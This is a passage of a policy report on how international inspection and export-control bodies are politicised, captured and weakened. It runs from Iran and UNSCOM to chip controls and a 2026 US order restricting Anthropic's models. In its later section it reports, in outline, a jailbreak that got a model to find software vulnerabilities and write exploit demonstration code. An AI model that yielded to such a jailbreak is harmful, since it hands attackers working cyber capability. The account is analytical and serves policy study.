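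In February 2006 Iran had barely begun to enrich uranium. By June 2025 it had enough 60 per cent enriched uranium for about ten bombs if enriched further, and it still had not explained the traces. Yet the resolution against it received eight fewer votes than in 2006. Of the countries that had voted in favour in 2006, Russia and China now voted against, and Brazil, Egypt and India abstained. Politics had also influenced India's earlier votes. India wanted the US Congress to approve a nuclear trade deal, and in January 2006 the American ambassador in Delhi said publicly that the deal would die if India did not vote against Iran.

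Other explanations account for part of the drop. About half of the Board's elected members change every year. Some governments may have accepted the evidence in 2025 but feared that a vote would wreck the Muscat talks, or blamed Washington for leaving the 2015 deal. Support recovered to 23 after Iran had kept inspectors out of the bombed sites for more than a year, so evidence still influenced some votes. But nothing in the evidence on Iran's uranium explains why Russia and China changed sides.

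Because of the missing voting records, researchers have turned to indirect measures. Wagner and Onderco (2015), in *Accommodation or Confrontation?*, asked more than 400 experts to rate governments' policies towards Iran in 2002, 2006 and 2009 on a scale from 1 (very accommodating) to 7 (very confrontational). They received 173 usable replies and analysed 34 democracies, giving 102 cases. They then tested whether military spending, trade or attitudes to punishment (measured by the share of a country's people in prison) predicted the ratings.

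Countries with more prisoners were more confrontational toward Iran, by about 0.8 points for each standard deviation increase in the prison population, or roughly half that without the United States and Israel. More trade with Iran in strategic goods such as oil was associated with a drop of about one point. Military spending mattered only without those two countries, and the government's political leaning did not matter. These governments had the same IAEA reports, so something other than the inspectors' evidence was shaping their policies.

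That is weaker evidence of politicised voting than it may seem. The ratings measure how governments wanted to respond to Iran, not whether they thought it had broken the rules. On the Board, all the democracies in the sample except South Africa voted together against Iran in 2005 and 2006, despite their different policies. Bargaining may have contributed to this agreement, but one would also expect it if most of them found the evidence convincing.

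In *Who Gets What from IOs?*, Getmansky studied the agency's technical aid, mainly between 2004 and 2012, when the average member received about $400,000 a year. Countries whose policy preferences differed from those of the United States were more likely to get aid when they sat on the Board or had accepted tougher inspections. Countries closer to Washington gained no such advantage. This fits the idea that rich members use aid to win over doubtful governments. Getmansky did not test whether those governments then voted differently, and the public data do not show whether a country without aid was refused or never applied.

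### An accurate finding that helps to justify force

The June 2025 vote raises a harder problem than bias, because even an accurate finding can be used to justify a war. Inspectors found a real breach, the Board confirmed it, and the bombing started the next day. Alvira refers to reports that Israel timed its strikes to follow the resolution and used it as a justification for war. The resolution probably did not cause the attack, since Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he had ordered preparations in November 2024 and had first planned to strike in April 2025. The vote did give supporters of the war an argument, but they had to leave out part of the record to use it.

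For a finding of non-compliance, Alvira explains, inspectors only have to show that nuclear material may have gone missing or that a state has broken its agreement. The finding does not prove that the state is building a bomb. Treating the vote as proof of an active weapons programme meant ignoring what the secretariat had reported two weeks earlier. Iran was selective too, quoting Grossi on the lack of proof while leaving out the uranium traces. Misuse of the findings is therefore well documented on both sides, though only one side used them to support bombing.

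Clean inspection findings have not protected states from attack. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor although inspectors had found nothing wrong there. In March 2003 ElBaradei told the Security Council that inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme in Iraq, and the United States invaded within two weeks. An agency that softened its reports to prevent wars would probably prevent few of them, and nobody could trust its favourable findings afterwards.

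The Board has more room for restraint than the inspectors do. The uranium traces were years old by June 2025, and talks were three days away. Members could have added nothing to the secretariat's report and postponed the vote, as they did between 2003 and 2005. That would have been a political decision about how to respond, but it would have been made openly and hidden no facts.

The war also damaged the inspection system that had produced the finding. Before the strikes, the agency estimated Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent at 440.9 kilograms. It now believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site, and it cannot account for the rest. Other governments may conclude that admitting inspectors gives an enemy a list of buildings to attack and a legal argument for attacking them. An AI authority could face the same reluctance, since a rival could cite an unreported training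 run as grounds for destroying a data centre.

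## Capture by member states

Governments fought over Iran fairly openly, in speeches and votes at the IAEA's Board. Capture is harder to see, because a member that controls a body's staff, information or decisions for its own ends can hide that control from the other members for years. The body's findings can stay accurate while a government uses the body's access or name for other purposes.

Findlay thinks it is unrealistic to expect a governing board to be apolitical. He compares a non-compliance case to an impeachment, which uses judicial language but is a political proceeding. His main concern is keeping politics on the board and out of the secretariat. A government can try to bypass the board in four ways. It can lend the staff who do the work, supply or withhold money, choose or remove the person in charge, or use the body's alerts, ratings and standards against its own targets.

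### Why UNSCOM borrowed its inspectors

The Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA dealt with Iraq's hidden nuclear programme. Many Council members expected the work to take no more than about a year, according to *Observations and Lessons Learned* by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC. So UNSCOM borrowed inspectors from armies, ministries and weapons laboratories and never built up a permanent corps.

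UNSCOM's spokesman, Buchanan, recalled in *Yale-UN Oral History Interview* (2001) that France gave protective suits and gas masks, Britain computers, the United States laboratory equipment and Germany helicopter support. Governments also paid the inspectors' salaries, and the UN added roughly $100 a day for hotels and other local costs. Only the support staff, such as accountants and secretaries, were on the UN payroll. Britain paid Buchanan's salary, although he had already left its Foreign Office.

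UNSCOM was also short of money. For a few years it ran on about $60 million from Iraqi assets that the United States had frozen, and then on donations, mainly from the Gulf states. Its first chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, complained that he spent much of his time raising money. From 1996 UNSCOM received 0.8 per cent of the revenue from Iraq's UN-supervised oil sales, and before long it was taking in more than it spent. Governments could no longer influence it through funding, but they still lent and paid its experts, and most of the spying that newspapers later reported took place in 1996 or later.

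### Two listening operations

After Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan in 1995, inspectors realised that Iraq had an organised system for hiding documents and materials from them. Buchanan said the people running it came largely from the security services and the Special Republican Guard, which also protected Saddam. Anyone who listened to their radios for weapons clues would also learn how his bodyguards worked. UNSCOM therefore had a legitimate reason to want the intercepts, and the United States, which wanted Saddam gone, had another reason to provide them.

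On 6 January 1999 *The Washington Post* and *The Boston Globe* reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's work to gather information on Saddam's security services, which helped it choose targets for its air strikes the previous month. *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, in Arms Control Today, reports that the Clinton administration confirmed much of the story. At UNSCOM's request, the administration had installed equipment in Iraq to intercept coded radio messages. The Americans passed the parts about weapons to UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy, and kept the rest to themselves. Lippman and Gellman reported in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (1999) that the monitoring had gone on intermittently for nearly three years, with equipment that the inspectors had secretly installed.

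Officials called the extra intelligence a byproduct of the inspections and denied working with UNSCOM to overthrow Saddam (Lippman and Goshko's *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*, 1999). They also pointed out that UN resolutions asked governments to help the inspectors, and blamed Iraq for using the same institutions to guard its weapons and its leader.

The second and more serious story appeared on 2 March, when the *Post* reported that American technicians had hidden antennas in equipment that carried pictures from UNSCOM's remote cameras to its Baghdad headquarters. The antennas picked up microwave traffic between Iraqi commanders and their units. According to Springer's account in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, this operation had nothing to do with banned weapons, and UNSCOM did not know about it. Butler, Ekeus and the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, denied knowing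 of it. A White House spokesman said that everything the United States did was meant to support UNSCOM, but would not comment on whether it had hidden the operation from UNSCOM (CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*).

American officials admitted the main outline of the first operation, but the evidence for the second comes from unnamed sources. The former inspector Scott Ritter went further and suggested that CIA officers on an inspection team in June 1996 might have organised a coup attempt, but he did not prove all his claims. In The Irish Times' *America 'exploited' UN Iraq arms inspectors*, Ekeus later accused the United States and other powers of using the inspection teams for their own ends, including to track Saddam's movements. His accusation carries more weight because he had been a harsh critic of Iraq.

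The first operation was only partial capture, because UNSCOM had asked for help and its leaders knew about the equipment, but the Americans held the recordings and decided what UNSCOM's chairman could see. If the *Post* was right about the hidden antennas, the second operation was full capture, since one member was using UNSCOM's equipment for a military purpose that the Security Council had never approved.

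Nobody has shown that the spying falsified UNSCOM's findings. Iraq had concealed a biological weapons programme until 1995, and by 1999 inspectors had eliminated most of its banned weapons. But news of the spying damaged UNSCOM's standing because it partly confirmed Iraq's old complaint that the inspectors were more interested in intelligence than in disarmament. Iraq had stopped inspections in August 1998 and the inspectors had left before the December air strikes, so the reports did not drive them out. The reports did, however, make it much harder to send UNSCOM back. Russia called for UNSCOM to be abolished, and the Council replaced it in December 1999. Inspectors did not return until late 2002, and Iraq worked on prohibited missiles while they were away.

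### What UNMOVIC changed

In *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*, the Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim (1999) sent the Council a panel's advice on how to resume inspections. Fourteen of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM or the IAEA, so it was hardly hostile to the inspectors. The panel still wanted the new body to have "a clear United Nations identity", to employ its own people wherever it could, and to use inspections only for the purposes in the Council's resolutions. It also said that intelligence should flow only from governments to the inspectors.

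The Council named the new body the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) and put Hans Blix, the former head of the IAEA, in charge. Under the published plan (United Nations, 2000), most staff would be UN employees, whom Article 100 of the UN Charter bars from taking instructions from any government. Extra specialists would come from a list of people UNMOVIC had trained, and would work on UN contracts. A government could lend an expert free of charge only in special circumstances and with Blix's express approval. The Arms Control Association describes the change as partly an attempt to stop national intelligence agencies from planting agents in the teams.

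UNMOVIC also allowed only Blix and one office to receive intelligence from governments. The head of that office had to judge how useful each item was, and could share sensitive material only with Blix and the people Blix named. Inspectors could ask a government to clarify its information and tell it what kind of material would help, but could not give it intelligence in return. UNMOVIC kept the fixed share of Iraqi oil revenue, so no government could cut off its funding by stopping donations.

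Under these rules, UNMOVIC risked losing much of what UNSCOM had learned, because about two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left by April 2000 and those on government contracts had to compete for the new jobs. An oath also could not reveal whether an inspector had a second employer, and UNMOVIC still depended on governments for tips it could not obtain itself. But the reforms seem to have worked, since no comparable scandal came out of the inspections of 2002 and 2003. In March 2003 Blix told the Security Council that the remaining work would take months, an assessment Washington did not welcome.

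An AI authority would also be tempted to borrow staff. Few people outside the leading AI companies and a handful of governments know how to examine a frontier training run, and nearly everyone who can do it works for an employer with an interest in the result.

### The removal of José Bustani

Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the first director-general of the OPCW in May 1997. Three years later the members reappointed him by acclamation for a second term, due to end in May 2005. In February 2002 the American representative asked him to resign. In March the United States asked the Executive Council to pass a motion of no confidence in him. The motion received 17 votes in favour and 5 against, with 18 abstentions, and failed because it needed the support of two-thirds of all the Council's members.

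The United States then called a special session of the Conference of the States Parties, where abstentions do not count. On 22 April the Conference dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions, so fewer than half of the 98 states taking part had voted to remove him.

The United States alleged poor financial management, a lack of transparency, low staff morale and negligence. Bustani answered these charges and said the real reason for removing him was political. He had been trying to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, and believed Washington feared OPCW inspections there would weaken its case for war. John Bolton, the State Department official who led the campaign against him, later said Bustani was simply incompetent. Both accounts could be partly true. But the members had praised Bustani's work when they renewed his term less than two years earlier. The OPCW's lawyers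 replied that some members already had doubts about his management in 2000 and supported him only because there was no other candidate. That is a weak excuse, since his first term still had a year left at the time and the members found a successor within two months of dismissing him.

Bustani took the OPCW to the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. The OPCW argued that the tribunal had no jurisdiction, because a director-general is not an ordinary member of staff and the dismissal was a political decision by the organisation's highest body. The tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* of July 2003 rejected both points. It held that the director-general was an international civil servant, and that ending a civil servant's contract early was an administrative act, whatever the motive and whoever took the decision.

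The judges found the official reasons for Bustani's dismissal "extremely vague", since the Conference had cited only a lack of confidence in him. They reasoned that if members could dismiss the head of an organisation at will, officials would be exposed to pressure and political change. Grave misconduct might justify a dismissal, but only after a fair procedure before an independent and impartial body, which Bustani had not received. The tribunal set the decision aside and awarded him his lost salary up to May 2005, plus €50,000 in moral damages.

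Bustani also argued that the Conference had misused its authority, because the United States had threatened to withhold its contribution if he stayed. The judges did not rule on that claim because they had already found enough to decide the case, but they did write that the Conference had "felt bound" to act at the insistent request of the United States. The United States exerted its influence mainly through Bustani's appointment, and by his account the threat to withhold money gave its request force.

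The ruling protects the independence of future directors-general less than it may seem to. It came 15 months after the vote, when Bustani's successor was already in office, and Bustani did not ask for his job back. The government that wanted him out got its way. It also paid only its share of the modest compensation, which came from the OPCW's common budget and so was partly funded by the seven states that had opposed the dismissal. Judges could hear the case only because Bustani had a contract of employment, so a member state could not have brought it.

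Removing the head of an organisation does not always change the organisation. In the same month, the Bush administration also ousted the American chair of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, who had refused to soften its reports, as Johnson recounts in *The Making of Global Governance*, the opening chapter of the book on how officials help to design new organisations. American diplomats campaigned abroad for an Indian economist to replace him. The economist won, said he was no "toady" of the United States and at once criticised its environmental policy. The panel's reports remained as grim as before. Johnson notes that two other UN bodies provide part of the panel's money, which weakens the threat of withholding American funds.

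There is no good evidence that Bustani's successor took orders from Washington either. The more lasting effect of Bustani's removal in April 2002 may have been to give later directors-general a reason to guess what the strongest member wanted, a habit that Liu found in other organisations.

### Capture from below

A government does not need to be powerful to capture part of an international body's work; controlling one of the body's outputs may be enough. Governments have used both Interpol and the Financial Action Task Force against their critics. Interpol passes information between the police forces of 196 countries, and the Task Force sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. Neither controls dangerous technology, but an AI authority that issued alerts or standards could be misused in the same way.

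Interpol is best known for the red notice, a request to find a wanted person and hold them until a court can decide on extradition. Its constitution forbids it to take part in political, military, religious or racial matters. Yet a police force can easily describe a political opponent as a fraudster or a vandal, and Interpol relies on the requesting force's account. The number of new red notices rose from about 1,400 in 2001 to nearly 13,000 in 2016, after a new computer system made requests much easier to send. National police can also send wanted alerts, known as diffusions, directly to one another through Interpol's network.

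In November 2018 Thai police arrested Hakeem al-Araibi, a Bahraini footballer who had criticised his country's rulers and had refugee status in Australia. Bahrain had obtained an Interpol red notice against him over an attack on a police station. Interpol withdrew the notice within days, because its policy since 2015 had been to refuse requests for notices against refugees from the countries they had fled. Thailand nevertheless kept al-Araibi in prison until February 2019.

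Interpol had already made its main reforms by then. A task force at its headquarters had started checking requests for red notices before publication, and in 2017 new rules gave an independent commission the power to order the deletion of improper files. In March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Interpol also stopped Moscow from sending diffusions directly to other countries, so that headquarters could examine them first. These changes are sensible, but al-Araibi's case shows that a check can fail. A later correction does not free someone another country has already detained. With thousands of requests a year, reviewers will also struggle to spot a political case that the police have presented as ordinary crime.

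The Financial Action Task Force writes standards, assesses how well countries apply them and publishes a "grey list" of those with serious gaps, which can make foreign banks wary of doing business there. In October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, it declared that non-profit organisations were "particularly vulnerable" to abuse by terrorists and asked governments to review their laws. This gave the many governments that already disliked independent charities and campaign groups an international standard to cite.

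In 2020, for example, a Serbian finance ministry office asked banks for the records of dozens of journalists and civic groups, and defended the request as part of its work against terrorist financing. That December, while the task force was pressing it to do more, Turkey passed a law that let the interior minister suspend charity officials facing terrorism charges. Turkish prosecutors had brought such charges against many peaceful critics.

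In 2016 the Financial Action Task Force changed its standard on non-profits, dropping the claim that the whole sector was particularly vulnerable to terrorist financing and asking for measures that matched the risk. In 2021 it began to study the unintended consequences of its rules, and in 2023 it stated more firmly that governments should not disrupt legitimate charities. Its assessors can now mark a country down for doing too much as well as too little. In 2024 they rated India only partially compliant with this standard, after human rights groups accused the government of using financial rules against its critics.

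This is a weaker case of capture than Interpol's. Bahrain got Interpol to send a request against a refugee, whereas Serbia and Turkey controlled nothing inside the task force and used their own officials and laws. They might well have harassed the same groups without the standard. But it gave them a respectable reason, and fear of the grey list made their legislators and banks less likely to object. The task force took 15 years to correct the standard's wording, and it cannot repeal the laws that governments passed in the meantime.

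## Export controls whose purpose changed

Bahrain and Turkey needed an international police alert or banking standard to use against their critics. Export controls are easier to redirect because each government already runs its own. A government can keep the same list of restricted goods and the same licensing office, but start using them against another country or for another reason. This purpose change can amount to mission creep, and outsiders easily miss it because nobody has to ask for a new power.

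### Lists, licences and consensus

Members of an export-control group agree on what to control, but each decides for itself which sales to approve. Suppose a German company wants to sell a precision machine tool to a factory in Vietnam. It checks the European Union's control list, which incorporates the Wassenaar Arrangement's list. If the tool is on the list, the company applies to the German licensing office, which asks who will use the machine and for what. If the office refuses, Germany informs the other Wassenaar members. Another member may still approve the sale of an almost identical machine to the factory, but it has to tell the rest within 60 days.

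According to Wasil and colleagues, working groups discuss technical changes to the list, and an annual meeting adopts them by consensus. A list entry identifies an object only by technical features such as its accuracy, speed or processing power. Each government sets its reasons for refusing a buyer in its own licensing policy, which it can change without consulting anyone.

The groups have no inspectors because they deal with what their own members sell, and each member's customs officers and prosecutors enforce the rules at home. They have no court because they have no treaty, so a government that licenses a sale the others dislike breaks only a political promise.

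### From the Soviet bloc to spyware

The United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in Paris in November 1949 to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. It eventually had 17 members: the NATO countries apart from Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to a communist country had to ask for an exception, which any other member could veto. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement cannot veto one another's sales.

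CoCom's targets shifted with American foreign policy, while the committee and its procedures stayed much the same. After China entered the Korean War, members applied stricter controls to it than to the Soviet Union, until Britain dropped the extra controls in 1957. In the 1980s members relaxed the rules for China because the United States had come to value it as a counterweight to the Soviet Union.

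The United States sometimes acted alone when its allies would not follow. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Ronald Reagan barred American companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to European companies using American technology under licence. Britain and France ordered their companies to deliver anyway, and Reagan lifted the ban in November.

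CoCom also had trouble detecting violations. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union large milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers, after describing them to Japanese officials as simpler models. Western governments learned of the sale because an employee of a trading company involved in it wrote to CoCom.

CoCom closed in March 1994, when its original enemy no longer existed. In 1996 its members and former opponents, including Russia, replaced it with the Wassenaar Arrangement, which kept much of the old industrial list. The new aim was to prevent destabilising build-ups of arms, such as Iraq's before it invaded Kuwait, and the founding document rules out directing the arrangement against any state or group of states. This change of purpose passes the three questions about authority, purpose and refusal fairly easily, because the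 governments closed the old committee and wrote down a new aim, and 33 of them chose to join.

Surveillance technology fitted the founding purpose less well. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, protesters in Egypt found a European company's offer to sell spyware in a state security building, and journalists in Tripoli found a French company's equipment for monitoring internet traffic. In December 2013 the Wassenaar members added both kinds of technology to the list, following British and French proposals. They said such tools could, under certain conditions, harm international and regional security. Many campaigners had wanted to protect dissidents from their own governments, which has little to do with arms build-ups between states.

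Each member still had to write the new entries into its own law, and the United States did not do so for years. In 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule on intrusion software, meaning programs that break into computers. Security researchers objected that it would cover the tools they use to test defences and might stop them from telling a foreign colleague about a flaw. The department dropped the draft, the Wassenaar members narrowed the wording in 2017, and American controls took effect only in 2022. The 2013 addition was a mild case of mission creep. It stretched the controls' purpose, but it was adopted by consensus and members could put off applying it without penalty.

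### The exemption for India

The Nuclear Suppliers Group was founded in response to India's 1974 nuclear test. From 1992, its members refused to sell reactors or fuel to any country that did not accept safeguards on all its nuclear material, except the five recognised nuclear powers. India kept its weapons plants closed to inspectors, so it could buy very little.

In July 2005 President George W. Bush and the Indian prime minister, Manmohan Singh, agreed to open civilian nuclear trade, a deal that later influenced India's votes about Iran. The United States needed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to waive its export rule for India, and each of the group's 45 members had a veto. In August 2008 Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and three other states held out for conditions, including an automatic end to the trade if India tested another weapon. American officials lobbied them hard, and India publicly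 repeated its voluntary moratorium on testing. The six states gave way on 6 September, about two weeks after the group first met to discuss the waiver.

The exemption had some merits. India promised to put 14 of its 22 reactors under nuclear safeguards, and it had a good record of not passing nuclear technology to others, unlike Pakistan, whose chief enrichment scientist had sold designs and equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea. But the exemption gave India trade that other countries had earned by giving up nuclear weapons, and importing fuel left more of its own uranium available for bombs.

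The members exempted only India, whose friendship Washington wanted as China grew stronger, rather than setting conditions that any state outside the NPT could meet. China then sold Pakistan two more reactors, saying it had agreed to supply them before it joined the group in 2004. Since 2016, China has opposed India's application to join.

The exemption bent the group's founding purpose, but it had proper authority, since every member agreed to it, and it gave the group no new power over anybody. Any member had the legal right to refuse, but a small state that refuses an American president on behalf of a general principle faces consequences, and none of the six was willing to do it alone.

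### Advanced chips since 2022

The United States needed the group's agreement to help India, but it restricted China's access to advanced chips without asking a group. A proposal to Wassenaar would have needed the consent of Russia, which was then at war with Ukraine. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China chips above a set performance level or equipment for making advanced chips, and it would normally refuse these licences. The rule also applied to chips that foreign factories made with American technology, as Reagan's pipeline ban had applied to European companies. This time important allies went along, with the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make much of the necessary machinery, introducing their own controls in 2023.

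American officials said that China used such chips for military systems, weapons modelling and mass surveillance. Three weeks before the rule, Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, had described a wider goal. He said that in some technologies the United States could no longer just stay a couple of generations ahead, and had to keep as large a lead as possible. Controls with that aim resemble CoCom's much more than Wassenaar's, because they try to hold back one rival's whole industry and not just a dangerous buyer.

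China complained to the World Trade Organization in December 2022 that the United States was stretching the concept of national security to justify protectionism. The United States replied that trade judges have no authority to review national security decisions. Its best argument for the controls is that the same chips can train a chatbot or a targeting system, and outsiders cannot check which a Chinese data centre is doing. Officials can therefore enforce only a ban on the whole country. China has since copied the method, announcing controls in October 2025 on foreign goods containing small amounts of its rare earths. It suspended them the next month as part of a trade truce.

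The security rationale has become harder to follow since 2025. That January, the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that also covered the weights of some AI models (the numbers learned in training, which anyone with enough computing power can use to run the model). Industry and American allies protested, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In August it agreed to license sales of a weaker Nvidia chip to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, and in December Trump offered to allow sales of a stronger one for 25 per cent. Officials argued that such sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, which may be true, but the fees do not reduce the risk of the Chinese army using the chips.

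In November 2026 a new rule targeted Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm briefing. The limit equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model announced in 2022. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Officials said these five countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported. None of the five is an American adversary, but their companies now need a licence for chips that qualifying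 American companies there can receive without one.

Diplomacy affects enforcement too. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to ABC News, Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China.

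Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025 because they had spurred Chinese competitors. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), published by the state-run Global Times, reports that Chinese analysts also expect a faster move to domestic chips, though they accept that tighter controls could partly limit access to computing power. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push users towards smugglers, offshore providers and models that nobody monitors. American prosecutors broke up one network that had used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Smuggling on that scale also suggests that the controls have some effect, since few people would smuggle chips they could buy legally.

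Buyers had no part in these decisions. Chinese companies, and since November Malaysian and Brazilian ones, face a condition set by one government, and few can find an equally good chip elsewhere. Judged by the three questions, the chip controls have much less authority than the Wassenaar list. They still serve a security purpose, but it is far broader than any the groups adopted.

### The 2026 order against Anthropic

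In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied the same law to AI models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first time officials had enforced export controls to restrict access to a model. The government had already used much of this legal method to restrict chip sales to China. Officials can send a company a private letter that immediately requires it to get a licence, with no public notice or chance to comment.

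Anthropic had released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public, while Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work, went to a small group of vetted organisations. On the evening of 12 June the company received a letter requiring it to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

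The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's protections. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the method could give users a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department's head of export controls, later told Congress that officials had acted on their own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

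Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the danger, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It then repeated the test with older models. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every model it tried could produce the same demonstration of the exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but anyone with access to the report and the other models could check it. If it is right, withdrawing Fable 5 denied attackers very little. Reading code to find its flaws is also routine work for defenders, and researchers had objected to the intrusion software rule on the same grounds in 2015.

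There were signs of another motive. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable abilities. This does not prove retaliation, and officials lifted the order after 18 days, which they would have had less reason to do if they mainly wanted to punish the company.

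The legal basis was thin. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that one of the provisions the department cited concerns military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, yet the order covered all foreign nationals. Officials can also treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. But someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives only an answer, not the model's weights or source code. The department had earlier classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not cover it.

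The government could argue that a rival can copy a model's abilities by collecting a huge number of its answers and training another model on them. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But under the department's guidance, potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. In November 2026 the department also formally deleted the category for model weights that the AI Diffusion Rule had created, which was the only entry on its control list written for AI models.

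### A licence in all but name

The June directive came ten days after Trump signed an executive order on AI that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models. Under the executive order, companies could volunteer to show their models to the government up to 30 days before release. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market think tank R Street, called the directive the very regime that the executive order had ruled out. Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article on the legal site Lawfare. He argued more fully in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that no single step created it, but that after June every company knew what might happen if it declined a request.

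OpenAI's behaviour supports him. On 26 June it limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it began a broad release only after officials agreed in July. According to S&P Global, Kessler warned in the same congressional hearing that his bureau could restrict the spread of a model if its developer ignored the voluntary route. A licence normally comes with published criteria, a deadline and some way to appeal. The administration has not published its framework, so companies face the requirement without those protections.

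On 26 June the department allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of American organisations, after judging that the company had dealt with "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later it lifted the controls, and both models were available again on 1 July. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also stopped a larger number of harmless coding requests. It also promised the government earlier access to its strongest models and a share of its computing power for testing. The episode may therefore have left the government better informed about new models, though it obtained these promises through a threat.

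The order fails on all three questions more clearly than any earlier case described here. A single department issued it without the interdepartmental review that normally precedes a licensing decision, and without clear authority from Congress. Stopping hostile hackers is a proper aim for export controls, but the order also shut out allied governments and Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could challenge it in court only after complying, and its foreign customers had nobody to appeal to. The European Union had secured access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, then lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

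### Groups or one state

The international groups changed their aims slowly and in small steps, because every member had to agree. Members widened the Wassenaar list to cover spyware and then spent four years correcting the wording. The United States made the large expansions, first to a rival's whole chip industry and then to foreign users of AI models, under its own law, and a few allies followed. Congress had also passed the first American peacetime export control law some months before CoCom, the earliest of the groups, began.

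A consensus rule therefore limits what the group can do, but has much less effect on a member that controls the supply. Reagan lost the pipeline dispute in 1982 because European companies could still build the equipment and their governments backed them. By 2022 a few companies dependent on American technology dominated the most advanced chips, and in 2026 the two models ran on servers controlled by an American company. An AI authority whose members had to agree on every restriction would have the same weakness, unless its treaty also barred members from cutting off countries that had kept to the rules.

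## How control bodies weaken

The United States wrote its own chip rules partly because Russia could veto any change to the Wassenaar list. Members weaken a control body when they go around it in this way. A body can lose access, money, votes or members while its treaty, headquarters and annual meetings stay unchanged. Findlay notes that all the main verification bodies depend on their members for political, financial and technical support, so members can weaken a body by withholding any of these.

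Inspectors can lose access suddenly. In September 2026, IAEA head Grossi said that inspectors had made only one field inspection in Iran in more than six months, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu*. Control bodies can also weaken more slowly, when members leave a power unused until hardly anyone is ready to use it, one government blocks decisions, dues arrive late, or a state leaves altogether.

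### The inspection nobody has demanded

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop a frivolous or abusive request only within 12 hours and with the votes of three-quarters of its members. The accused state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive. It can cover sensitive equipment and negotiate which rooms to open, but the inspectors have up to 84 hours to check the allegation.

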